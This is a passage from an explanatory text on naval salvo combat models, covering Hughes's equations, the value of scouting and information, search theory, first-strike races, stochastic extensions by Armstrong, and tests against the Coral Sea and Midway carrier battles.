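Better information also helps only up to a point. σ cannot exceed 1, because a fleet that can aim all its missiles gains no extra ones by knowing more. Once B's scouting is perfect, more information can help in this equation only by letting B catch A less prepared, and δ cannot fall below zero. Even with perfect scouting and complete surprise, B needs a third as many ships as A. If one B ship surprises six A ships, it disables three, and the other three can send about 24 missiles at a ship that can stop six.

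In Hughes's fuller model, every multiplier, including those for training and decoys, can only reduce what the ships could do in ideal conditions. In his view, training cannot raise a fleet above its designed strength, and good command can only bring it close to that strength.

To get below one ship for every three, B would need more missiles per ship or an enemy that is easier to disable. Doubling a surprised fleet's defences would make no difference, because δ is zero and the defences drop out of the condition. If its staying power doubled, however, the number of attackers needed would rise from two to four. Hughes therefore recommends more ships or tougher ones as the best protection for a fleet whose scouting may fail.

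Lieutenant Timothy Smith made the first practical use of the model in a 1991 thesis, which set a single frigate against groups of small, fast attack craft. He had served in an American frigate that escorted tankers in the Persian Gulf. His figures are secret, but Hughes reports that even modest numbers of these craft put the frigate in trouble. To win, the frigate had to find them first, with helicopters or some other reliable means, and then attack very effectively before they could attack.

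### What it is worth to know more about the enemy

Besides the enemy's location, a commander may want to know how good the enemy's defences are, how much damage the enemy's ships can take, and which of them are already out of action. In a 2003 article, Lucas and McGunnigle used two very simple models to compare the value of information with that of superior force. McGunnigle had already studied the question in his master's thesis.

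In *An Exploratory Analysis of the Military Value of Information and Force*, McGunnigle (1999) added chance to Hughes's equations and simulated 120 match-ups between identical fleets of two to six ships, 1,000 times each. Giving one side an extra ship as its only advantage helped that side in every match-up.

Perfect knowledge of the other side's defences also helped throughout, because blue could send each target enough missiles to overwhelm it. McGunnigle then also told blue how many hits each enemy ship could take, so blue fired exactly enough missiles to disable one ship before moving on to another. This usually helped, but sometimes left blue worse off than if it had known nothing.

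This happened when ships had plenty of missiles and staying power compared with their defences and numbers. The enemy's random fire damaged most or all of blue's ships, while blue's careful fire disabled some enemy ships and left the rest untouched. McGunnigle explains that a few undamaged ships fight better than a larger group of damaged ones.

The problem was how blue used the information, since a commander who knew that using it would lead to a worse decision could ignore it. McGunnigle says that blue's rule was sensible but not necessarily the best. The result is still relevant to real fleets, because their commanders also follow rules that may not suit the battle they are in.

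He also set one or two large American warships with the Aegis air-defence system against eight to sixteen coastal craft. The American ships could take unacceptable losses even with almost complete information about the enemy.

Military officers may expect more from information than it delivers. McGunnigle tested this with a simple game. Each side placed ten units, with strengths from 1 to 10, on ten positions. The stronger unit won each position, and the side with more positions won. A player could have an information advantage, seeing some of the opponent's placements in advance, or a force advantage, with stronger units. Thirty officers and senior defence analysts played each version five times against a computer.

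| Player's advantage | Games won with the best possible play | Games won by the 30 participants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 31% |
| Sees one position | 47% | 39% |
| Sees two positions | 68% | 64% |
| Sees three positions | 86% | 77% |
| Every unit stronger by 1 | 69% | 68% |
| Every unit stronger by 2 | 92% | 91% |

The participants gained less from information than they could have, even though the best move was simply to beat each visible unit by one point and sacrifice the weakest unit to a visible 10. Extra strength helped them as much as it helped the simulated player, because using it required no skill.

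After the games, McGunnigle asked them to compare the two kinds of advantage. Seeing two positions is worth almost exactly as much as one extra point of strength, but 26 of the 30 thought it was worth more. The game has no salvos and nobody moves first, so it does not measure the value of scouting at sea. But their answers suggest that experienced people can overrate information, even straight after seeing how often the side that has it wins.

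Haug also simulated an information advantage in the same 120 match-ups. Blue had perfect damage assessment, so after every salvo it knew which enemy ships were out of action and stopped firing at them. The table compares this with his four other small advantages. Haug divides blue's fractional loss by red's, the reverse of Hughes's ratio, so a lower figure is better for blue.

| Blue's advantage | Average share of blue lost | Average share of red lost | Blue's loss divided by red's |
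|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect damage assessment | 46% | 59% | 0.78 |
| One more ship | 38% | 91% | 0.42 |
| One more missile per ship | 38% | 91% | 0.42 |
| Each ship can take one more hit | 19% | 54% | 0.35 |
| Each ship can stop one more missile | 12% | 59% | 0.20 |

Information ranked last among the advantages and added little to the others. Stopping one more missile gave a ratio of 0.20 by itself and 0.17 when combined with damage assessment.

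The comparison somewhat understates the value of information, because the other steps were large. Ships in these match-ups could stop only one to three missiles, so stopping one more improved their defences by at least a third and sometimes doubled them. More importantly for first strikes, damage assessment cannot help until the second salvo, when there is damage to assess, so its low score does not measure the value of finding the enemy first.

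Damage assessment became much more useful when Haug changed how missiles were distributed among targets. In the first set of battles, each missile was equally likely to go to any enemy ship. In the second, a ship that had already been targeted was more likely to be targeted again, as might happen to the nearest ship or the flagship. With four targets, for example, the chance that the second missile would follow the first rose from one in four to two in five. This bias carried over from one salvo to the next, so a fleet without damage reports kept firing at ships it had already disabled.

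Without such reports, neither side lost more than about 80% of its ships on average in any match-up. When blue alone had them, it destroyed more than 80% of red's ships in the most common cases. When both sides had them, each lost more than 70% of its ships in over 60% of the match-ups. Haug concluded that denying the enemy this information is at least as important as having it. If both fleets have equally good information, neither gains an advantage and both lose more ships.

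### Putting numbers on scouting and readiness

Hughes warned that in most studies nobody knows what values to give σ and δ. He wrote that analysts had good mathematics for a fleet's own search but had failed to combine searching and shooting in a single assessment. He called the methods for working out how far a fleet could reduce the enemy's scouting "weak and undeveloped".

There is no general rule about whether a navy should improve its scouting or its alertness. Lalis, who had found no patterns among the other attributes, also varied these two against each other, and the better choice depended on nearly everything else in the battle. Apart from the advantage of numbers, the only exception Hughes allowed to this lack of pattern was the often crucial need to attack decisively before the enemy can launch.

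The result is also uncertain because the same ship may fight very differently with a different crew. In *A Modern Naval Combat Model*, a thesis Hughes co-advised, Hatzopoulos (1990) tried to add leadership, morale and training to the salvo equations, along with scouting and alertness. Hatzopoulos, a lieutenant in the Greek Navy, thought a quick and intelligent decision could transform a naval battle, and cited Admiral Arleigh Burke's remark that the difference between a good leader and a bad one is about ten seconds.

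Hughes took from him the idea of a multiplier between 0 and 1 for a crew's skill, which reduces the number of missiles the crew can aim and the number it can stop. The multiplier is easy to place in the equations, but its value is very hard to determine. Hatzopoulos calls human factors essentially qualitative and difficult or even impossible to quantify with confidence.

The best available values were rough judgements. Hatzopoulos reproduces a morale scale by Trevor Dupuy, a retired US Army colonel who studied land battles. The scale gives excellent morale a value of 1.0, good 0.9, fair 0.8, poor 0.7 and panic 0.2.

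These values strongly affect the result of the six-ship battle. If B's crews have excellent morale and A's have good morale, A aims 43 missiles instead of 48 and stops 32 instead of 36. In a simultaneous exchange, A then loses 5.9 ships and B loses 2.7, whereas two equally confident fleets would lose 4.55 each. Nobody could reliably tell excellent morale from good before the battle, but in the model the difference leaves A with 0.1 ships instead of 1.45.

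## The race to detect, decide and hit first

In the salvo equations, the analyst chooses the order of fire. In a real battle, it depends on how long each side takes to find the other, how long its missiles fly, and its *decision time*, the time from detecting a target to launching at it. Finding the enemy is partly luck, and a separate mathematical theory covers it.

### How long it takes to find a fleet

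In *Search Theory*, Richardson traces the field to a US Navy research group on antisubmarine warfare during the Second World War. The mathematician B. O. Koopman and his colleagues there had established many of the field's basic concepts by the spring of 1942.

One of these was *sweep width*, the width of the strip of sea that a moving sensor effectively searches. A sensor that detects everything within 10 miles and nothing beyond has a sweep width of 20 miles. Multiplying sweep width by the searcher's speed and the hours spent searching gives the area the searcher can sweep. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996), which explains Koopman's work to rescue planners, defines *coverage* as that area divided by the area of the region searched.

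A coverage of 1 means that the searcher has swept an area as large as the whole region. It does not guarantee success, because a searcher moving at random crosses some places twice and misses others. To find the probability, call the sweep width W, the length of the searcher's path L and the size of the region R, and assume that the target is equally likely to be anywhere in it. Cut the path into n short pieces. Each piece sweeps an area of WL/n, so the chance of finding the target on it is WL/nR. The chance of missing the target on every piece is (1 − WL/nR)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−WL/R) as n grows. The path length is speed V times time T, so:

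Probability of detection by time T = 1 − e^(−λT), where λ = WV/R

In a random search the *detection rate* λ is constant, so after an hour without success, the chance of success in the next hour is the same as it was at the start. The average time to detection is 1/λ. For example, an aircraft with a sweep width of 100 nautical miles and a speed of 300 knots sweeps 30,000 square nautical miles an hour. In a region of that size, λ is 1 per hour, and the aircraft has a 63% chance of finding its target within one hour and 86% within two.

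An orderly search does better than a random one. At a coverage of 1, a perfect sensor on evenly spaced parallel tracks always finds the target, and the standard model of visual search from the air gives a 79% chance of finding it. The Coast Guard therefore treats the random formula as a lower bound for organised searches, but says it may be a reasonable estimate for real ones because navigation errors, weather and moving targets disturb the search pattern.

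The rate stops being constant if the search starts from an old report. A fleet that left a known position t hours ago at speed U could be anywhere in a circle of area πU²t². As the circle grows, the detection rate falls. For a search that begins s hours after the report, adding up the falling rate gives:

Probability of detection by time t = 1 − e^(−(WV/πU²)(1/s − 1/t))

Alan Washburn, who wrote the textbook *Search and Detection*, tested this formula in *Expanding Area Search Experiments* and found it an imperfect but reasonably good approximation for evasive targets. Under the formula, delay greatly reduces the chance of detection. Suppose an aircraft with a sweep width of 20 nautical miles and a speed of 200 knots looks for a 25-knot fleet. It has a 64% chance of ever finding the fleet if it starts two hours after the report, and a 40% chance if it starts after four hours.

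Detecting an object is different from recognising it. The Coast Guard gives the example of the International Ice Patrol, whose airborne radar picks up ships as well as icebergs. The operators normally detect each object twice, work out its course and speed, and use these to tell ships from icebergs. A fleet that needs a similar second look before firing takes longer to get from first contact to launch.

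### A simple race between two fleets

The following example uses invented numbers. Fleets A and B search for each other, with detection rates λA and λB. Once a fleet detects the other, it launches as soon as its decision time has passed. B's strike goes unanswered if its missiles arrive before A launches.

B has to detect, decide and wait for its missiles to arrive, while A only has to detect and decide. Let Δ be B's decision time plus its missiles' flight time, minus A's decision time. B must then detect A at least Δ before A detects B. If Δ is zero or more, the probability of an unanswered strike by B is:

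λB/(λA + λB) × e^(−λAΔ)

The first part is the chance that B detects first. The second is the chance that A searches for a further period Δ without finding B.

Δ is negative if A's decision time is longer than B's decision and flight times together. B can then detect second and still hit first, and the probability is:

1 − λA/(λA + λB) × e^(−λB|Δ|)

B fails in this case only if A detects first and B then takes longer than |Δ| to find A.

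In the starting case, A's detection rate is 1 per hour and B's is 2 per hour. Missiles fly for half an hour, and each side takes 15 minutes to decide. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

| Case | Δ | B's strike unanswered | A's strike unanswered | Both launch before either is hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30 minutes | 40% | 12% | 47% |
| B's detection rate rises to 10 an hour | 30 minutes | 55% | under 1% | 45% |
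| B decides instantly | 15 minutes | 52% | 7% | 41% |
| A's detection rate falls to 0.5 an hour | 30 minutes | 62% | 7% | 30% |
| A needs 2 hours 15 minutes to decide | −90 minutes | 98% | under 1% | 1% |

In the starting case, B detects first in two-thirds of battles, but often not early enough to hit A before A launches. Making B's sensors five times as good raises its chance of an unanswered strike from 40% to 55%. Perfect sensors would raise it only to 61%, because B's missiles would still take half an hour to arrive, and A would have a 39% chance of finding B and launching before they hit. B gains more by becoming harder to find. Halving A's detection rate raises B's chance of an unanswered strike to 62%, slightly more than perfect sensors would.

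A minute saved by B and a minute lost by A have the same effect on Δ. But B has only 15 minutes of decision time to cut, and cutting all of it gives B 52%. A's delay has no such limit, so a long delay by A can help B far more than cutting the last few minutes of B's own decision time.

B can sometimes win this race without superior surveillance and reconnaissance, though they help, and Solomon, in *Parrying the 21st century's first salvo*, describes them as a prerequisite for attacking effectively first. If B's detection rate were only 0.5 an hour, half of A's, and A took 2 hours 15 minutes to decide, B would still land an unanswered strike 69% of the time.

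How much flight time limits the value of sensing also depends on how quickly the fleets usually find each other. Suppose their detection rates are equal and the other times stay as in the starting case. If each fleet takes ten hours on average to find the other, one of them lands an unanswered strike in 95% of battles, because half an hour of flight is short compared with the search. If each takes 12 minutes on average, this happens in only 8% of battles. When both sides have excellent sensors, most battles become exchanges of fire, unless one side is much slower to decide.

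### Saving time and taking it from the enemy

Armed forces have tried to shorten decision time for decades. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain* (2003), the US Air Force wanted to strike mobile targets in under 10 minutes, and its chief of staff, General John Jumper, had made cutting that time one of his top priorities. A *kill chain* is the sequence of steps from finding a target to checking the damage.

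Flight time has since become a larger part of the problem, because modern air defences force attackers to fire from farther away. According to an article on the defence site War on the Rocks, a cruise missile flying at the speed of sound takes 20 minutes to cover 200 miles. Even if the decision takes no time, the strike takes twice as long as the Air Force's goal.

In the starting case, doubling the speed of B's missiles would raise its chance of an unanswered strike to 52%, the same as with instant decisions. However, according to the article, hypersonic weapons are costly and slow to develop, and designers have to trade payload for speed. If B can afford fewer of the faster missiles, it may hit first with a salvo too small to get through A's defences.

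The other approach is to delay the enemy. The Mitchell Institute (2023), an American airpower think tank, writes that China's armed forces have developed countermeasures, including physical and non-physical attacks, to degrade or defeat every step in US kill chains. This is evidence of what China is trying to do, but not of how much delay it could cause in a war. In the race, jamming that adds 15 minutes to A's decision time helps B as much as making its own decisions instantly would, and jamming that adds two hours raises B's chance of winning to 98%.

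Considering only the order of events leaves out another benefit of speed. A fleet moving at 30 knots after B locates it could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,590 square nautical miles when B's missiles arrive 45 minutes later. If B launched instantly, the circle would cover about 710. Unless the missiles receive updates in flight, they have to find the target in that area themselves. Removing B's last 15 minutes of delay may therefore improve its aim, and so its scouting effectiveness σ, more than its chance of hitting first.

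### Sensors that give their users away

The race model treats the two detection rates as independent, but a fleet that uses its radar raises both. *The passive and active periods for the intermittent use of an active sensor to detect an evasive target* (2013) analyses this problem for a searcher whose target only listens and, once alerted, can locate the searcher from its transmissions. The searcher therefore alternates between silence and transmission to surprise the target. The paper first finds the silent periods that minimise missed chances of detection, then the active periods that maximise the average detection width.

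In the starting case, suppose B uses its radar more and doubles its detection rate to 4 an hour. If A's rate also doubles, B's chance of an unanswered strike falls from 40% to 25%. B gains from the extra transmissions only if they raise A's detection rate by less than about a quarter.

A fleet may still have to transmit. In Galvin's invented scenario for a wardroom discussion, an American force has to keep an enemy's fast missile boats in port. If the Americans only listened for transmissions, the boats could avoid detection by staying silent, so the Americans have to use radar. An officer suggests spreading out the ships so that the enemy's crude listening equipment would detect only one at a time, while the Americans could concentrate their missiles on any boat they found. The captain worries that the ships would lose the advantage of defending together.

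Detections may also coincide because bad weather blinds both fleets, or because fleets with similar sensors see each other at nearly the same moment as they approach. If the two fleets always detected each other simultaneously, B would never land an unanswered strike in the first four cases of the table, because its missiles would arrive after A had launched. B would always land one in the last case. The more closely the two sides' detections coincide, the more the outcome depends on decision time.

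### Firing back before the missiles arrive

We have assumed so far that A learns nothing from B's launch. In practice, A may see the missiles coming and fire before they hit. Filipoff calls this a "last-ditch salvo" in *Fighting DMO, Pt. 4*. A ship about to be hit has a strong reason to fire the missiles it could otherwise lose.

B's missiles fly for half an hour and A takes 15 minutes to decide, so A has to notice them in the first half of their flight. If A first sees them 20 miles away, and they cover 10 miles a minute, it has two minutes. A therefore needs a distant lookout, such as an aircraft, or has to make most of its decision in advance. If A managed to fire back in half of the cases where it otherwise wouldn't, B's chance of an unanswered strike would fall from 40% to 20%. Perfect sensors would leave that chance at about 30%.

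A's reply also has to be well aimed to do any damage. The incoming missiles may show the direction of the attack but not the distance to B. A fleet without precise positions can fire at a whole area instead. Armstrong adapts the salvo equations to that case in *Salvo Combat With Area Fire* and credits the idea to a thesis by Mahon about warships fighting truck-mounted missile launchers. The launchers had little staying power and no active defences, but they were partly concealed, so the ships had to fire at the area.

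If A fires on warning and the warning is false or the aim is poor, it wastes missiles it could have used later in the battle. Filipoff stresses that navies have limited numbers of these weapons and need a long time to produce more.

Firing can also expose the attacker. In *An Analysis of Artillery Shoot-and-Scoot Tactics*, Shim and Atkinson (2018) calculate when guns should move, given that staying in one place lets them fire faster and more accurately but makes the enemy more likely to locate them. A missile force that launches everything in one salvo can move immediately, but a 30-knot ship can get only 15 nautical miles from its launch point in half an hour.

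### Outranging the enemy

A fleet that can fire from beyond the enemy's range doesn't need to detect or decide faster. Suppose fleet B's missiles have a range of 300 nautical miles and fleet A's have a range of 200, and B finds A at 300. A may detect B immediately, but it has to close 100 nautical miles before it can fire. At 25 knots that takes four hours, even if B stays still.

Adding those four hours to A's decision time, and changing nothing else from the starting case, gives B an unanswered strike more than 99.9% of the time. The result would be almost the same if B's missiles took an hour to arrive instead of half an hour. Hughes's unassailable ship, which outranges its enemies and keeps its distance, wins the race this way.

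B must still find and identify A at the longer distance. If B's missiles have twice the range, B has four times the area to search, and its detection rate with the same aircraft falls to a quarter. A longer missile flight also gives the target more time to move. Long-range missiles therefore substitute for speed only if the fleet's scouting can cover their full range.

### Models that combine searching and shooting

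Some analysts had combined searching and shooting in models of duels between individual weapons long before Hughes complained that the two were treated separately. Dubins and Morgenthaler (1961), in *Inclusion of Detection in Probability of Survival Models*, observed that few published studies seemed to examine how the chance of surviving missile combat in the air or in space varied with the ability to detect. They built simple models that used both combatants' detection times.

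The closest precedent for the race between A and B is *Stochastic Duels with Random Detection* (Kwon and Bai, 1978), which adds random detection times to an existing duel model and includes a worked example with constant rates of detection and fire. This approach did not become standard. Wand, Humble and Wilson (1993) wrote in *Explicit modeling of detection within a stochastic duel* that until recently duel models had not represented detection explicitly, so analysts had needed a new model for each tactical situation.

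*A Single-Shot Noisy Duel with Detection Uncertainty* (Sweat, 1971) examines the choice of when to fire, which a simple race leaves out. Two duellists approach each other, each with one shot. Red can see Blue from the start, while Blue detects Red at some random distance, and Red doesn't know when this has happened. If accuracy improves as they get closer, Red can fire early and risk missing, or wait and risk being shot first. A fleet that has found its enemy faces a similar choice between firing on a rough position and waiting for a better one.

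Computer simulations can include more of the battle. In *Distribution of Firing Directions in a Coordinated Surface-to-Surface Missile Engagement*, Utaaker (1999) simulated moving ships that detect targets, share the information and fire missiles. Utaaker, a Norwegian naval officer, wanted to know whether missiles should approach from many directions, as his navy recommended, or along one line, as the air force preferred. *Aggregate combat modeling using high-resolution simulation* (2026) similarly simulates a tank battle, with separate models for detection, line of sight and fire, and uses the results to estimate the loss rates that a simpler model needs. The same method could supply values for salvo models, although a tank battle is closer to the steady fire that the square law describes.

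Barlow (2022), in *Stochastic Duels for Evaluating Ground-Based Anti-Ship Systems*, modelled a missile battery on shore fighting a warship. As Barlow, Kress and colleagues summarise the work, the battery moves after firing to make the ship's return fire less effective, while the ship has both interceptors and offensive missiles. Barlow concluded that the results support Hughes's advice to fire effectively first, and that the battery needs to mass its missiles in one salvo.

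## Tests against carrier battles, wargames and missile attacks

Navies have fought few missile battles of the kind Hughes described, so most of the evidence for his model comes from Second World War carrier battles, wargames and computer simulation. Testing the model against a real battle is difficult because each battle happens only once. If the equations predict a loss of three ships and the fleet loses five, the equations may be wrong or the fleet may have been unlucky. An analyst can't tell which without knowing how much luck can change the result.

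### Adding chance to the equations

In 2005 Armstrong published a version of the model that includes chance. He made three quantities random: the number of well-aimed missiles each ship sends, the number each ship stops, and the damage each hit does. If a ship fires n missiles and each has a probability p of being well aimed, it sends np well-aimed missiles on average. The *variance*, which measures how widely the number spreads around its average, is np(1 − p). The same formulas give the average and variance of the number of missiles a ship stops.

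Armstrong adds these up for each fleet and combines them:

Average hits = average number well aimed − average number stopped

Variance of hits = variance of number well aimed + variance of number stopped

The variances add because good or bad luck on either side changes the number of hits. If each hit costs the target fleet v ships on average, with a standard deviation of s (the square root of the variance), then:

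Average loss = average hits × v

Variance of loss ≈ average hits × s² + variance of hits × v²

The full formula has a small correction for cases where the defenders could have stopped more missiles than arrived. Armstrong assumes that losses follow a bell curve, cut off at zero and at the size of the fleet. He keeps the formulas simple enough for a spreadsheet.

In his main example, two identical fleets of six ships exchange salvos. Each ship fires eight missiles, each with a 50% chance of being well aimed, and makes four interception attempts, each with a 50% chance of success. On average, two hits put a ship out of action. If every result matched its average, each fleet would face 24 well-aimed missiles, stop 12 and take 12 hits, exactly enough to disable all six of its ships.

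With chance, the variance of the number of hits is 12 + 6 = 18. Armstrong sets s at 0.2 ships, so the variance of the loss is 12 × 0.04 + 18 × 0.25, or about 5, and its standard deviation is 2.2 ships. Nine-tenths of this variance comes from the number of hits, and only a tenth from how much damage each hit does. The battle now has four possible results:

| Result of one exchange | Without chance | With chance |
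|---|---|---|
| Both fleets destroyed | 100% | 29% |
| Only A has ships left | 0% | 25% |
| Only B has ships left | 0% | 25% |
| Both have ships left | 0% | 21% |

On average, 0.88 ships survive from a fleet of six, which is not far from the zero that the basic equations predict. But the average describes few actual battles, because a fleet loses all its ships 54% of the time and otherwise has about two left. The average is above zero because a fleet cannot lose more than six ships, so bad luck in some battles cannot cancel out the ships that good luck saves in others.

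Including chance also makes the thresholds in the basic equations less sharp. In another of Armstrong's examples, two equal fleets of six ships destroy each other under the basic equations, and adding a seventh ship to one side guarantees its victory. With chance included, the seventh ship raises that side's probability of victory from 19% to 67%.

The condition for a disarming strike changes in the same way. In the first example, each fleet fires the 48 missiles that the basic equations require to disarm the other, but succeeds only 54% of the time. By Armstrong's formulas, a 95% chance of leaving no survivors would take about 64 missiles, a third more.

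Armstrong also found that a stronger fleet does best in predictable conditions, such as calm weather, with proven weapons and familiar tactics. A weaker fleet loses the average battle, so it should look for unpredictable conditions. It should also put its resources into either attack or defence, because if it divides them evenly, the stronger fleet outclasses it in both.

### When missiles fail together

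Armstrong's formulas contain several approximations. *A Verification Study of the Stochastic Salvo Combat Model* (Armstrong, 2011) compared their results with those of a simulation in 486 scenarios, each run 50,000 times. The attackers fired 18, six or two missiles, and the defenders could attempt as many interceptions as there were missiles, or half as many. Armstrong also varied the missiles' accuracy, the interceptors' success rate, the way damage varied from hit to hit, and how far the attacking missiles succeeded or failed together.

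When each missile's success was independent of the others, the formulas closely matched the simulation, even in battles with only two missiles. In a typical case, the simulation gave an average loss of 0.679 ships and the formulas gave 0.678. Across the 162 scenarios of this kind, the formulas underestimated the standard deviation of losses by about 1%.

In the other 324 scenarios, the missiles tended to succeed or fail together. This can happen if the attacker fires the whole salvo in the wrong direction, or if one cloud of decoys fools every missile. The formulas still gave roughly the right average loss, but their standard deviation was about 29% too low. When Armstrong adjusted the formulas to allow for this, their standard deviation was about 17% too high.

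Suppose two missiles each have a 50% chance of success. If their outcomes are independent, both succeed 25% of the time and both fail 25% of the time. With a correlation of 0.4, the highest Armstrong tried, both figures rise to 35%, so the spread grows even though the average is still one success.

For a first strike, the most important extreme is complete failure. Armstrong models the correlation by giving the missiles one shared source of failure as well as individual ones. With 67% accuracy and a correlation of 0.4, the shared source makes the whole salvo fail about 16% of the time, however many missiles it contains. If 18 missiles with the same accuracy were independent, the chance of all of them failing would be about two in a billion. Firing more missiles protects an attacker against individual failures, but not against a shared one such as having the wrong position for the enemy fleet.

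Armstrong calls his study a verification, meaning a check that the formulas work as he designed them to. It does not show that they describe real battles. He left out high-lethality battles because overkill would have hidden the differences he was looking for, so the study did not test the formulas under the conditions in which a first strike is most decisive.

### The carrier battles of 1942 and 1944

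The carrier battles are the closest historical parallel to an exchange of missile salvos. Hughes used the four big battles of 1942 to derive his rule that one air wing could put one enemy carrier out of action. Thirteen of the 23 carriers engaged in those battles were put out of action, and by November each side had only one still operating.

Before the war, naval aviators thought that one air wing would destroy more than one carrier, which would have made battles even more unstable. Hughes's lower figure comes from these battles, so its agreement with them is not an independent test. The agreement does show that one simple rule can roughly describe four battles fought in quite different circumstances.

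The rule stopped working in June 1944, when the two navies fought near the Marianas. American fighters and anti-aircraft guns had become so effective that Hughes had to subtract the defence separately, as in his later missile equations, instead of including it in a net figure for each air wing. This change supports the form of those equations, though only one carrier battle took place that year.

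### Coral Sea

In May 1942 the American carriers *Lexington* and *Yorktown* fought the Japanese carriers *Shokaku* and *Zuikaku* in the Coral Sea, while Japan was preparing to invade Port Moresby in New Guinea. It was the first battle in which the opposing fleets never came within sight of each other. Wirtz (2026) writes in *Was the Battle of Midway Won or Lost?* that both sides wasted their main strikes on the first day because they misidentified the ships they had found. The Japanese sank an oiler and a destroyer, and the Americans sank a light carrier that was escorting the invasion force.

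The next morning, the fleets found each other at about the same time. Each launched about 70 aircraft, and the two strikes arrived almost together. *Lexington* sank, *Yorktown* was temporarily disabled, and *Shokaku* was badly damaged. *Zuikaku* took no hits but lost so many aircraft that the Japanese considered her largely ineffective. The carrier equations include only damage to the ships, so they leave out aircraft losses like these.

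Armstrong and Powell (2005), in *A Stochastic Salvo Model Analysis of the Battle of the Coral Sea*, examined how much the results for the same forces could have varied by chance. They built one version of the model in which each squadron of about 18 aircraft succeeds or fails as a unit, and another in which each aircraft succeeds or fails independently.

| | Squadron version | Aircraft version |
|---|---|---|
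| American carriers out of action, average | 1.55 | 1.82 |
| American range in 90% of battles | 0 to 2 | 1.48 to 2 |
| Japanese carriers out of action, average | 1.48 | 1.44 |
| Japanese range in 90% of battles | 0 to 2 | 1.15 to 1.73 |

The averages are similar, but the ranges differ. In the squadron version, either side could have lost both carriers or neither. The difference comes from how far the aircraft succeed or fail together, a problem that appeared again in the later verification study. Armstrong and Powell think the truth lies in between, because aircraft in a squadron met similar cloud and gunfire but did not all get the same results.

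The averages are weak evidence for the model. For the aircraft version, Armstrong and Powell treated the actual result as the average and worked backwards to find the inputs. For the squadron version, they used Hughes's rule of one carrier per air wing. Both versions were therefore bound to give averages close to what happened. The two versions are more useful for estimating how a change to the American force would have affected the result.

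The next table shows the average number of Japanese carriers put out of action minus the average number of American ones, so a higher figure is better for the Americans.

| American force | Squadron version | Aircraft version |
|---|---|---|
| As it was | −0.07 | −0.38 |
| Two carriers sailing apart | +0.54 | +0.44 |
| A third carrier | +0.15 | +0.41 |
| More fighters, fewer bombers | −0.38 | −0.38 |
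| Better-coordinated air defence | +0.23 | +0.15 |
| The last three changes together | +0.97 | +0.99 |

Sailing apart helps in Armstrong and Powell's analysis because they assume that the Japanese would have found and attacked only one of the carriers. The advantage therefore depends on poor Japanese scouting. If the Japanese had found both, each carrier would have defended itself without the other's fighters.

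More fighters alone did not help, because the Americans would have had fewer bombers. Combined with a third carrier and better coordination, more fighters reduced average American losses to about a tenth of a carrier in one version and to zero in the other. The Americans had roughly this advantage off the Marianas two years later. In 1942, sending four carriers would have given them a 95% chance of disabling both Japanese carriers, but they would have needed 11 or 21, depending on the version, for a 95% chance of losing none.

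All these cases assume simultaneous strikes. Armstrong (2014), in *The salvo combat model with a sequential exchange of fire*, changed the equations so that one side's losses reduce its reply. The results closely matched those of a simulation. Applied to Coral Sea, the equations suggest that attacking first would have helped the Americans more than an extra carrier.

In the basic equations, with the inputs from the aircraft version, an American first strike disables 1.44 Japanese carriers. The remaining 0.56 can send about 14 aircraft to the target, and American fighters stop 12 of them. The Americans then lose only a tenth of a carrier, compared with about 1.9 if both sides strike at once. Striking first gives them an advantage of 1.34 carriers, compared with 0.41 from adding a third carrier.

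If the Japanese had struck first, the Americans would have lost about 1.9 carriers and disabled almost nothing in reply. The order of the strikes therefore makes a difference of more than three carriers in a four-carrier battle. The calculation assumes that a damaged carrier loses the use of its aircraft in proportion to the damage, and that no aircraft had taken off before the carrier was hit.

### Midway

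A month later, four Japanese carriers attacked the American base on Midway Island, where three American carriers were waiting for them. The Americans sank all four and lost one of their own. Bongers and Torres (2017) argue in *Revisiting the Battle of Midway* that this was close to the expected result, although historians have often called the victory a miracle.

Two economists at the University of Málaga adapted the salvo equations to the Battle of Midway and simulated it 100,000 times. The Japanese lost all four carriers in about 50% of the simulations. The Americans most often lost none, and they lost exactly one in about 35%. The economists put the chance of a Japanese victory close to zero and conclude that Japan could never have won.

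They also tried four changes to the battle. The last two rows of the table show the sum of the average losses from two rounds of strikes.

| Case | Japanese carriers lost | American carriers lost |
|---|---|---|
| As fought | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| 35 American dive-bombers that got lost find the Japanese carriers | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| *Zuikaku* joins as a fifth Japanese carrier | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| The Japanese launch at once with the aircraft they have ready | 3.9 | 1.9 |
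| The Japanese find the American carriers earlier | 3.6 | 2.3 |

These odds are less reliable than they look. Bongers and Torres based most of the inputs on what happened in the battle, so, as they acknowledge, a lucky result would look like a normal one. They had no information about how much the inputs could vary, so they assumed the same standard deviation for each. A larger standard deviation would have made unusual results more common.

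The paper's own five-carrier case also fits poorly with the claim that Japan could not win. In its strike-by-strike simulation, two American strikes disable about two of the five Japanese carriers, and one Japanese strike disables about 1.5 of the three American carriers. Japan would then have about three carriers left and the Americans one or two.

The paper's result for the case in which the Japanese find the American carriers earlier is also doubtful. Bongers and Torres assume that 69 Japanese aircraft reach the American fleet. By their figures, American fighters stop 16 of them, about 22 of the other 53 score hits, and each hit disables a fifth of a carrier. That is enough to disable more than four carriers. The Americans had three, yet the paper reports an average loss of 1.68 in the first exchange.

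None of the four changes lets the Japanese strike first. Bongers and Torres accept that Japan would have had a chance if its carriers had stayed hidden and its scouts had found the Americans early. Their results are therefore consistent with the view that the order of the strikes decided the battle.

The timing supports this view. American scouts found the Japanese carriers at 5:52 a.m., and the American carriers began launching at 7:06. A Japanese scout reported American ships at about 7:28 but did not identify any carriers until 8:20. That left Vice Admiral Nagumo, the Japanese commander, about an hour before aircraft from the American carriers began to arrive. His flagship spent most of that hour recovering the aircraft that had bombed Midway. By the time the Japanese launched their own strike at 10:58, three of their four carriers were out of action.

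Slow identification took 52 minutes, nearly as long as the time left to decide. Nagumo also had to choose between launching a small strike immediately and a larger one later. In the simulation, launching immediately raises American losses from about one carrier to two but does not save the Japanese carriers, because the American aircraft are already on their way.

Wirtz puts more weight on Japanese mistakes. The US had used intelligence to place its carriers where they could find the enemy first, but the Japanese had left behind carriers that might have joined the battle. They also stayed within range of Midway while its aircraft attacked them repeatedly. The strike that destroyed three Japanese carriers was the seventh to reach their forces in two days.

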